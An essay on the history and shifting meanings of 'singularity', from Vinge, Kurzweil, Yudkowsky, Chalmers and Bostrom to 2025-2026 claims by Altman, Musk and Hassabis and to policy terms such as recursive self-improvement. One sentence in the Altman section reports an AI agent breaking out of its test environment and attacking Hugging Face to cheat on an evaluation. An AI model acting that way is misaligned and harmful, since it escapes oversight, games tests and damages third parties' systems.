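The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word to a much larger audience with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He defined the Singularity as a future period when technological change is so rapid and its impact so deep that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, on the website LessWrong, describes this definition as vaguer than the earlier one, in which the word meant the arrival of machine superintelligence and the failure of prediction that would follow.

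Kurzweil was more specific in a set of questions and answers about the book. He said machines would gain access to their own design and improve themselves in a faster and faster cycle. The point when progress became too fast for unenhanced humans to follow would "mark the Singularity", and he set the date at 2045. He expected the machine intelligence created in that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

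Kurzweil got the date by extending trends. His "law of accelerating returns" holds that information technology becomes exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. In the sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil (2024) reported that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as when the first book appeared, a doubling about every 16 months. His graph of the trend starts in 1939, but he thinks the trend goes back at least to the 1880s.

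These are real measurements, but 2045 doesn't follow from them alone. An exponential has no special date, as Kelly and Modis objected, so the date depends on the threshold, which the trend doesn't determine. If Kurzweil had chosen a million times human intelligence instead of a billion, he would have needed ten fewer doublings. At 16 months each, that brings the Singularity forward by about 13 years, to 2032. A threshold of a trillion would delay it until about 2058.

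By 2024 Kurzweil had shifted his emphasis, describing the Singularity as people merging with AI by adding "layers of virtual neurons in the cloud" to their brains. He still expected it in 2045. The New Republic's *The Prophet* quotes his claim that people will then have extended their minds "many millions-fold".

This definition separates Kurzweil's Singularity from Vinge's even if all of Kurzweil's forecasts come true. According to the summary on the sequel's cover, AI will exceed human intelligence by the end of the 2020s and become superintelligent, vastly better than people at almost everything, during the 2030s. For Vinge, that would already be the singularity. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, a talk from the same year as Kurzweil's first book, Vinge (2005) again described the essential change as "creativity and intellect that surpasses present-day humans". So on Kurzweil's timetable,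 Vinge's event comes five to fifteen years before Kurzweil's.

### Looking past the event horizon

Kurzweil agreed with Vinge that nothing would become infinite. He thought that even if intelligence filled the universe, it would be limited to about 10⁹⁰ calculations a second, unless it could spread to other universes. He wrote that people find it hard to see past "the event horizon of the historical Singularity", just as they find it hard to see past the event horizon of a black hole.

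Kelly criticised the concept in *The Technium*, his online book. He described a threshold in a black hole beyond which nothing about an object's future can be known, and said that Vinge had applied this metaphor to technology. Kurzweil replied in May 2006 with *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, in which he said that seeing past the horizon was "difficult rather than impossible". He cited Hawking radiation, the particles that a black hole slowly gives off. Hawking had argued in the 1970s that this radiation carries almost no information about what fell in, but Kurzweil noted that Hawking had since changed his mind. If the radiation carries the information in coded form, an outside observer could in principle learn about the inside.

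The comparison with black holes is a poor basis for forecasting. A black hole with the mass of the Sun would take about 10⁶⁷ years to evaporate, and nobody knows how to decode what comes out. Kurzweil also attributed the difficulty of seeing past the horizon to the high density there, but a horizon can form around matter no denser than water.

He had a better argument in the 2005 book. Nobody has been inside a black hole, but physicists can still draw conclusions about one by reasoning, and he thought people could have "meaningful insights" into the Singularity in the same way. But physicists can calculate what happens just inside the horizon using a theory of gravity that has passed many tests outside black holes. Forecasters have no comparably tested theory of superhuman minds.

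Kurzweil extended his curves straight through the Singularity. He put the computing power of civilisation in 2099, more than half a century after the event, at 10⁶⁰ calculations a second. By his lower estimate for the brain, all living people together manage about 10²⁶, and the machine intelligence created in 2045 would amount to a billion times that, or about 10³⁵. To get from there to 10⁶⁰ in 54 years, computing power would have to double about every eight months. That is faster than the price trend he reported, but it is still steady growth.

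Vinge extended hardware trends only as far as the arrival of superhuman minds, because he expected the old models to fail at that point. Kurzweil assumed the trends would continue past it when he gave his figure for 2099. If people can know nothing useful about a world shaped by superhuman intelligence, Kurzweil had no grounds for that figure.

Kurzweil's forecast is easier to reconcile with Vinge's mild claim. He predicted how much computing there would be, and he asked how anyone with a present-day brain could imagine what the civilisation of 2099 would be "capable of thinking and doing". Someone could correctly predict the amount of computing without knowing what thoughts it would produce. But Kurzweil's forecast went well beyond the amount of computing, since he also predicted that people would join their minds to machines.

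In his 2024 book, Kurzweil moved away from the event horizon comparison. He traced the word to division by zero and to the infinitely dense point at the centre of a black hole, and said he used it as a metaphor for people's inability to comprehend such a radical shift "with our current level of intelligence". But he expected people to improve their own minds quickly enough to adapt. In 1982, Moravec had told Vinge that he disliked the name for much the same reason. If people's minds improve along with the machines, the future is incomprehensible only to those who try to understand it too early or decline to be enhanced.

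### Three schools that disagree

Yudkowsky divided the discussion into three schools in a September 2007 essay for the blog of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He gave each school a core claim and a strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so people should expect more change than they saw in the past | Progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive | Kurzweil, John Smart |
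| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will be far weirder than most science fiction | Predicting a superhuman mind takes a mind at least as smart, so the future after that is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can use their intelligence to make themselves smarter still | Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one other of similar size, and intelligence surges far past the human level before physical limits stop it | Good, Yudkowsky |

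Yudkowsky thought the three core claims supported one another, so a person could consistently believe all of them. For example, if technology accelerates, people will probably build superhuman minds sooner, and those minds could then accelerate technology further.

The strong claims conflict. Yudkowsky's example was someone who predicts the year 2099 by extending Moore's Law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This contradicts both the strong event-horizon claim, that such minds are unpredictable, and the strong intelligence-explosion claim, that they would make progress faster than Moore's Law predicts. If machines match human designers in 2045 and computer speed keeps doubling every two years, it will double 27 times by 2099. On the reasoning in Yudkowsky's 1996 essay, it would double infinitely many times by 2049, or as many as physics allows.

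The other two schools conflict, though he didn't work through how. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion predicts that superhuman minds will keep improving themselves, and quickly. If the future after the first such mind were absolutely unpredictable, nobody could know this, since the machines might stop at the first improvement.

Yudkowsky was annoyed to see the schools "mashed up into Singularity paste". He was even more annoyed by a fourth meaning, "Apocalyptism", used by people who had read about the subject third-hand and dismissed it as a religion for geeks. He also rejected the Extropian FAQ's inflexion point, because he thought a school needed premises and conclusions as well as a definition. That objection is slightly unfair to Eder and McCluskey, who did argue that a fastest period must exist. But his main complaint was that they didn't say what would follow from it, and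 they didn't.

Yudkowsky thought the event-horizon thesis was the word's original meaning, since Vinge had introduced it. But Yudkowsky's name for that school has caused some confusion. Vinge's original image was the singularity inside a black hole, while Kurzweil, whom Yudkowsky put in a different school, built his explanation of the word around the event horizon.

People also used "singularity" for ideas outside the three schools. Sandberg's 2009 survey lists nine meanings, though he agreed that most of them fell into roughly the same three groups. The others included a crisis in which a growing and increasingly interconnected society becomes unstable, and a shift to a new form of organisation, as when single cells first combined into animals. The ninth was progress that becomes infinite in a finite time, which few people, if any, thought plausible. Sandberg noted that even Vinge's 1993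 essay used several of the nine.

One of Sandberg's models shows how easily superhuman intelligence could arrive without accelerating change or an intelligence explosion, two other ideas that "singularity" is used to name. Suppose machine intelligence rises by one point every year, on a scale where mice score 10 and almost all humans fall between 95 and 105 (the numbers are invented). Machines take 85 years to get from the mouse to the bottom of the human range, and most people notice little. They then pass almost everyone within ten years. This could look like a sudden leap to people at the time, even though the rate of progress stayed the same.

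### Chalmers and the core sense

David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, became interested in the subject as a student, before he had heard the word "singularity". He wrote his 2010 paper after being invited to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York. He regretted that academics had mostly ignored Good's argument, and suggested that they might have been put off by how speculative it seemed.

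Chalmers distinguished an intelligence explosion, in which each machine designs a more intelligent one, from a speed explosion, in which each designs a faster one. Either could happen alone. He then combined them by supposing that each machine takes two years, by its own clock, to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. After ten generations, machines would be about a thousand times as fast and 2.6 times as intelligent. Those generations would take nearly four calendar years, and infinitely many more would follow in the next day and a half. Chalmers said this process "would truly deserve the name" of singularity, though he accepted that the laws of physics would stop it before it reached infinity.

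He found people using the word in three senses:

- In the loose sense, ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences.
- In the "very strict" sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity.
- In the moderate sense, which he thought was "perhaps the core sense", there is an intelligence explosion through Good's recursive mechanism, with or without a speed explosion or an infinity.

Chalmers said he would always use the third. This made "singularity" a synonym for Good's "intelligence explosion", and he treated the two terms as interchangeable from the start of *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries on his 2010 paper. He was partly following existing usage, since he had opened the 2010 paper by observing that the intelligence explosion "is now often known as" the singularity.

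Of Chalmers's three senses of "singularity", only the loose one includes unpredictability, which comes from the speed of technological change. In Vinge's version, it comes from minds that people can't understand, however slowly those minds might transform the world. None of Chalmers's senses quite matches Vinge's, although Chalmers credits him with introducing the term.

His main argument makes no use of unpredictability either. He argued that there will be human-level AI before long, AI more intelligent than any human soon after, and, soon after that, AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He allowed for "defeaters", such as a nuclear war or a decision to prevent it. He took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his conclusion could be true even if the last step took a working lifetime. Much of the rest of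 the paper is about how to improve the chances of a good outcome, which assumes that people can foresee some of the effects of their actions.

Focusing on Good's mechanism was a sensible choice for a philosopher, because Chalmers could break it into premises and defend each one. That would have been much harder with a general sense that the future is hard to predict. His argument doesn't support Vinge's claim that we can't see past the singularity, though a reader who knows the word's history might think it does.

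The table compares the main uses of "singularity". Some answers require judgement, because the authors didn't always separate a definition from an expected consequence.

| Who | What "singularity" means | Does it need superhuman minds? | Does it need unpredictability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | The creation of superhuman intelligence and the break in history that follows | Yes | Unclear; in 1998 he included a mild form |
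| Hibbert and colleagues | The time when technological progress is fastest | No | No |
| Yudkowsky in 1996 | The end of a series of ever quicker doublings in machine speed | Yes, though they need only be faster | No |
| Kurzweil | A transformation of human life around 2045, in which people merge with AI | Yes, including enhanced humans | No, though unenhanced people can't fully comprehend it |
| Chalmers | An intelligence explosion through Good's mechanism | Yes | No |

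These differences would matter if people ever had to decide whether a singularity had happened. Imagine that in 2032 engineers build a machine well beyond the best human minds. Each later improvement is harder than the last, so progress stays steady, and economists still forecast about as well as they do now. By Vinge's definition, the singularity happened in 2032, though he would have been wrong about what it would be like. Chalmers would say there had been no singularity, because there was no explosion. Kurzweil would say it hadn't happened yet, because people hadn't merged with the machines. Eder and McCluskey couldn't answer until progress had clearly begun to slow down.

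## Why did many researchers drop the word, and who uses it now?

Many researchers dropped "singularity" in the early 2010s because it had too many meanings and reminded people of religion. They often went back to Good's phrase, "intelligence explosion". In 2025 and 2026 the heads of several AI companies revived the word, usually to say that a huge change has begun. They rarely mean that the future is unknowable, since they go on to forecast it in some detail.

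### A new name for the Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. In January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. The immediate reason was a deal with Singularity University, which Kurzweil had co-founded to run courses on new technology. In December 2012 Singularity University bought the institute's conference, the Singularity Summit, and the institute agreed to give up its name so that people would stop confusing the two organisations.

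MIRI (2013) cited market research to explain its new name. Researchers had said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan", and they recommended a very general name because an organisation's work can change. MIRI modelled its name on ones such as "Santa Fe Institute" and "Institute for Advanced Study", which reveal almost nothing about what people do there.

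The announcement doesn't criticise the idea of a singularity, and the institute's mission was still to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society. But it now wanted a different audience. When its new website opened, MIRI described a shift from "movement-building" to technical research. A dramatic word probably helps to build a movement, but it is less useful for recruiting mathematicians, who may worry about how their employer's name sounds to colleagues.

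The new name is weak evidence that researchers had turned against the word, since the institute might have kept the old one if nobody had bought the Summit. The titles of its staff's publications are better evidence. In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, then the director, and his colleague Anna Salamon published "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", although the book it appeared in was called *Singularity Hypotheses*. In 2013 Muehlhauser republished his series of online essays "Facing the Singularity" as *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*. That same year, Yudkowsky titled his study of cognitive reinvestment "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics".

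Good's phrase "intelligence explosion" made it easier to divide the subject into separate claims. Muehlhauser and Salamon argued that there was a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, and a good chance that vastly superhuman AI would follow through an intelligence explosion. They also argued that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one could do enormous good. A reader can accept any of these claims and reject the next. The last predicts what superhuman machines might do, so the argument depends on people being able to know something about that.

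### Bostrom's reasons

Bostrom (2014) chose not to use the word "singularity" in *Superintelligence*. He wrote that people had used it confusedly in many different senses, and that it had acquired "an unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". Millenarians expect a coming age of perfection. Most of these senses and connotations had nothing to do with his argument, which was about an intelligence explosion and machine superintelligence.

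Bostrom knew these connotations well. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, he had become a transhumanist about twenty years earlier, joining a "fractious quasi-utopian movement" that expected accelerating technology to lead to the Singularity. In 1998 he had told Vinge that people were using the word to mean at least three different things.

An author can deal with the ambiguity of "singularity" by defining it, as Chalmers did, but readers who associate the word with immortality and gleaming cities will still do so.

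Bostrom also wanted to keep his argument separate from growth curves. He reports an estimate by Hanson that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years in farming societies and every 6.3 years in industrial ones. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to about two weeks. Bostrom says he places little weight on this pattern, and that there are stronger reasons to take machine superintelligence seriously. If he had called his subject "the singularity", readers might have thought they could refute him by finding a flaw in the curve.

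Critics made the religious comparison anyway. Pacific Standard's *The Singularity Could Destroy Us All*, a review of Bostrom's book, used the word he had removed. It compared Bostrom's discussion of whether superintelligence would emerge slowly or quickly to Christian disputes about whether the Rapture will come before or after the Great Tribulation.

### "The Rapture for nerds"

In Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), a character calls the Singularity "the Rapture for nerds", as SF Encyclopedia notes. Many evangelical Christians believe in the Rapture, when Christ will take the faithful up from the Earth. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Rapture of the Nerds by Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow* credits MacLeod with the first use of the phrase and describes it as dismissive and ironic, though in the novel the nerds turn out to be right. The wording "rapture of the nerds"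 is now more familiar, partly because Stross and Doctorow used it as the title of their 2012 novel.

Others made the comparison more seriously. In his 1998 comments on Vinge, the novelist David Brin placed the singularity in a long tradition of hopes that people would rise to a higher state. Most earlier versions relied on prayer, good conduct or mental discipline, and the newer ones on technical knowledge. Sandberg's complaint about people who treated the singularity like the will of God came from the same discussion.

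Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the most detailed comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), which set popular books by Moravec and Kurzweil beside ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In both he found people who felt out of place in the present world and expected a radically new one, where they would have purified bodies. In Moravec's version, people leave their ageing bodies by copying their minds into machines. Geraci also argued that such promises helped robotics and AI researchers win prestige and money.

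None of this shows that the forecasts are false. Suppose astronomers announce that a comet will hit the Earth in ten years, and that only people in deep shelters will survive. The announcement resembles many prophecies because it has a date, a catastrophe and a small group who will be saved, but we would test it by checking the comet's orbit. Bostrom makes a similar point about AI forecasts, which had been too optimistic since the 1940s. He writes that some people's past overconfidence doesn't imply that machines with human-level intelligence are impossible or will never exist.

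The comparison is a good reason to give less weight to believers' confidence. Someone who badly wants to escape death may come to believe in the singularity even if it is unlikely. If such a person has a 90 per cent chance of believing in it whether or not it is coming, their belief is no evidence either way. A less hopeful engineer might have a 60 per cent chance of believing if it is coming and 20 per cent if it isn't, so her belief should triple the odds. Learning that an enthusiast was wishful means their testimony no longer counts as evidence, but it doesn't make the singularity less likely than it seemed before they spoke, and their arguments still need an answer.

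The criticism is most effective against Kurzweil's promise of greatly extended lives and minds, because people would like to believe it. It is much less effective against Good's argument, whose premises are about the design of machines. Someone could accept those premises and still dread the result, as Good himself eventually did.

The criticism is also strong against the claim that nothing can be known. The Los Angeles Review of Books essay points out that if an "opaque wall" hides everything after the singularity, "each vision becomes as good as any other". Someone who predicts a transformation nobody can describe will never have to admit a mistake about what it was like. Von Foerster's population formula at least gave numbers people could check against a census.

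### Altman's gentle singularity

*The Gentle Singularity*, an essay Sam Altman published on his blog in June 2025, begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT.

Although Sam Altman said we had passed the event horizon, he still made predictions with dates. He thought 2026 would probably bring systems that could "figure out novel insights" and that 2027 might bring robots able to do tasks in the real world. He expected whole classes of jobs to disappear and the cost of intelligence to fall close to the cost of electricity. He thought people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes. His forecast for 2026 came true. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* reports that AI models had solved a range of open mathematical problems by that summer.

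Altman did write that it was "hard to even imagine today" what people would have discovered by 2035, and that nobody knew how far intelligence could go beyond the human level. This is close to Vinge's mild claim. But while Vinge expected people to find the new world incomprehensible, Altman expected that living through the change would "feel impressive but manageable", with each new wonder soon becoming routine.

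Altman also gives "event horizon" a different meaning. Vinge was interested in what people outside the horizon couldn't see, while Altman takes the position of an astronaut who falls through a black hole's horizon and can't go back but notices nothing special. He remarks that so far the approach to superintelligence is "much less weird than it seems like it should be".

In *Past the event horizon?*, Kahn (2025) instead interpreted the phrase as the point when AI begins to improve itself. Altman's essay partly supports this. He thought the most significant use of advanced AI might be to speed up AI research, and he called the current situation "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" because people were still doing much of the work. On either interpretation, he could be past the horizon and still know a good deal about what comes next.

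Altman may have meant that the change is now irreversible, but he doesn't explain what made it so. He describes progress as "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. If he is right, no point on the curve marks the horizon, for the same reason Kelly and Modis objected to singularities on exponentials. Something else would have to mark it, such as the moment when governments or companies could no longer stop.

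In July 2026 Altman stated the claim more directly, saying on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). A few days earlier, an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation.

### Musk's point of no return

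Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, had been making the claim since January, when Peter Diamandis, the other co-founder of Singularity University, interviewed him on the podcast Moonshots with Peter Diamandis. In the transcript, *Elon Musk on AGI Timeline* (2026), Musk calls AI and robotics a "supersonic tsunami" and says "We're in the singularity". LaPresse (2026) quotes him explaining on the same programme that the singularity is "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon".

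Musk again uses the comparison with the astronaut who can't go back. He doesn't seem to mean that the future is unpredictable, because he made several predictions in the same conversation. He expected a universal high income and social unrest, and he thought that "based on current trends" China would far exceed the rest of the world in computing power for AI. Vinge thought that extending current trends would fail as a method at the singularity.

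Two weeks later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Musk said he expected AI to be smarter than any individual human by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest, and smarter than all of humanity together by about 2030 or 2031 (PPC Land, 2026).

These dates don't fit his earlier use of the word. The Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk’s big warning on the AI ‘singularity’* gives his definition as the point when artificial intelligence surpasses human intelligence. By that definition, if his Davos forecast was right, the singularity was still up to two years away when he announced that it had begun. In 2023 he had also said it was "very difficult to predict" what would happen once AI exceeded human limits, so he once associated the event with unpredictability, even if that wasn't part of the definition.

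By early 2026 Musk seemed to be using the word for a period rather than a point. In February he described a new social network for AI agents as the beginning of the singularity (Ma, 2026, *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*). On the podcast Cheeky Pint he suggested that people would find themselves in the singularity and think, "Okay, we've still got a long way to go." Electrek (2026) points out that he had predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across all kinds of mental work, by 2025, and moved the date to 2026 when it didn't arrive. His claim that the singularity is in its early stages is harder to refute because it sets no deadline.

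### Hassabis's foothills

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, used a more cautious image when he closed Google's developer conference in May 2026, saying that humanity was at "the foothills of the singularity". In an interview afterwards, he said that he and his colleagues had "debated it back and forth", and that in his interpretation the word "means the era that we're in" (Albergotti, 2026, *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*).

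Hassabis gave a longer explanation at Stanford the same week, which McDowell (2026) published in June. He expected AGI around 2030, give or take a year, and thought it would change life so much that it would begin "a new human era". He used "the singularity" to mean the period around AGI's arrival, and had chosen the word partly because he thought society needed to hear it. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) also reports his view that only a few years remain to prepare.

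Hassabis put more emphasis on uncertainty than Altman or Musk. He complained that some of his peers were "way too certain" in their pronouncements. He thought he could say some things about the general direction, but a lot depended on what people did in the next few years. That uncertainty should shrink as governments and companies decide what to do. Vinge thought the future was unpredictable because superhuman minds would make the important choices, for reasons people might never follow, so the uncertainty he described would remain even after those decisions.

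### Who still means unpredictability?

Journalists who use the word now mostly define it by unpredictability. Live Science defines the singularity as the threshold beyond which humans cannot predict how AI will advance, and credits the idea to von Neumann, although Ulam's sentence doesn't mention prediction. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that in Kurzweil's version progress becomes impossible to predict, although Kurzweil published a figure for computing power in 2099. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* defines it slightly differently, as the point when people can no longer keep up with how quickly AI improves itself. Readers who know these definitions may therefore think Altman and Musk are claiming more than they are.

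In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined the word, so he tried several definitions himself. He argued that technology had not grown beyond human control, since people could still switch AI off. He also argued that people had not merged with machines and that there was no age of abundance. He rejected the idea that people could no longer foresee the future, and called it "laughable" to suggest that AI had reached the level of Good's ultraintelligent machine.

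Marcus has a strong case about Good's definition, which is very demanding. Some of his other evidence is less relevant, such as the employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI and then hired people again. That counts against forecasts of mass unemployment, but an intelligence explosion could begin inside a few AI laboratories while other employers were still hiring. METR's evidence from that autumn, which showed AI speeding up research at one company, is more relevant, though it falls well short of proving that an intelligence explosion is under way.

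Altman and Musk seem to prefer using the word to mean a point of no return, which is even harder to check. The Week quotes Bostrom's comparison with someone who glides over a black hole's event horizon and is cut off from the rest of the universe for ever, although "everything still seems the same as before". If so, people couldn't tell by looking around whether they had crossed. They would have to know whether AI development could still be stopped, and nobody has tried to stop it. Marcus is sure that it could be, and Musk apparently thinks it couldn't.

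Bostrom was cautious. He saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, but noted that current systems didn't keep learning from experience, so using one was like working with a brilliant recruit for whom it was "always their first day at the job". Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, dismissed the whole discussion as "made up".

Some writers still use the word but admit that it causes trouble. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* acknowledges "considerable confusion" over its different definitions and gives its own: a radical discontinuity in history that begins with the emergence of AIs comprehensively more intelligent than humans. This is close to Vinge's definition but doesn't depend on his explanation of the name.

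### The terms in papers, policies and law

Researchers, companies and governments usually choose other terms, and these commit them to quite different things.

| Term | Where people use it | What the user has to defend |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Research papers | AI progress feeds on itself strongly enough to outrun the growing difficulty of further progress |
| Recursive self-improvement | Company policies and proposed US law | AI systems do the work of building better AI systems, at whatever speed |
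| Superintelligence | Bostrom's book and much of the research since | A mind greatly exceeds humans at nearly everything, however it came about |
| "Super Intelligence" | US executive order of 29 September 2026 | Nothing beyond the existing legal definition of AI |

In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson gave "intelligence explosion" a fairly precise test in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They assume that AI systems do all the research on AI software and that the supply of computer chips stays fixed, then ask how many times the software's efficiency doubles when the total amount of research done so far doubles. Progress speeds up if the answer is more than one and slows down if it is less than one, even though the AI systems keep improving themselves. If the answer is 1.5, each doubling of the total research takes about 71 per cent as long as the one before.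 If it is 0.5, each doubling takes about 41 per cent longer.

People who use the phrase this way make a numerical claim that could be wrong, and they don't have to claim that the result is unforeseeable. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. They then discuss the decisions people would face during such a period and which of them they could prepare for.

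"Recursive self-improvement" is a weaker claim because it includes machines that keep improving their successors but more and more slowly, which would not be an explosion. A company that wants to use the term in a safety policy therefore has to specify how much self-improvement it considers too much.

OpenAI did so in its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, which sets out the abilities that would require extra safeguards. It treats a model as capable of recursive self-improvement if the model either amounts to a superhuman research scientist or produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its models o1 to o3, which would have to take about four weeks. Outsiders would know what to measure, though they might dispute the measurements.

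Lawmakers have a harder job, because they have to define what to ban. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. In November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) in the magazine Reason. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that using tools to make better tools is as old as flint, and in computing as old as compilers, which translate code into machine instructions. A ban that covered every programmer who used an AI assistant to work on an AI model would cover most of the industry. Supporters of any ban also have to assume that inspectors could recognise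 recursive self-improvement in time to stop it, which would be impossible if it began by crossing a horizon that nobody notices.

The American government's term is the least demanding. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" when they mean AI, but left the legal definition of AI unchanged, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, so an email spam filter probably qualifies. If Vinge's "superhuman intelligence" meant what the order calls "Super Intelligence", the singularity as he defined it would have happened decades before he wrote his essay.
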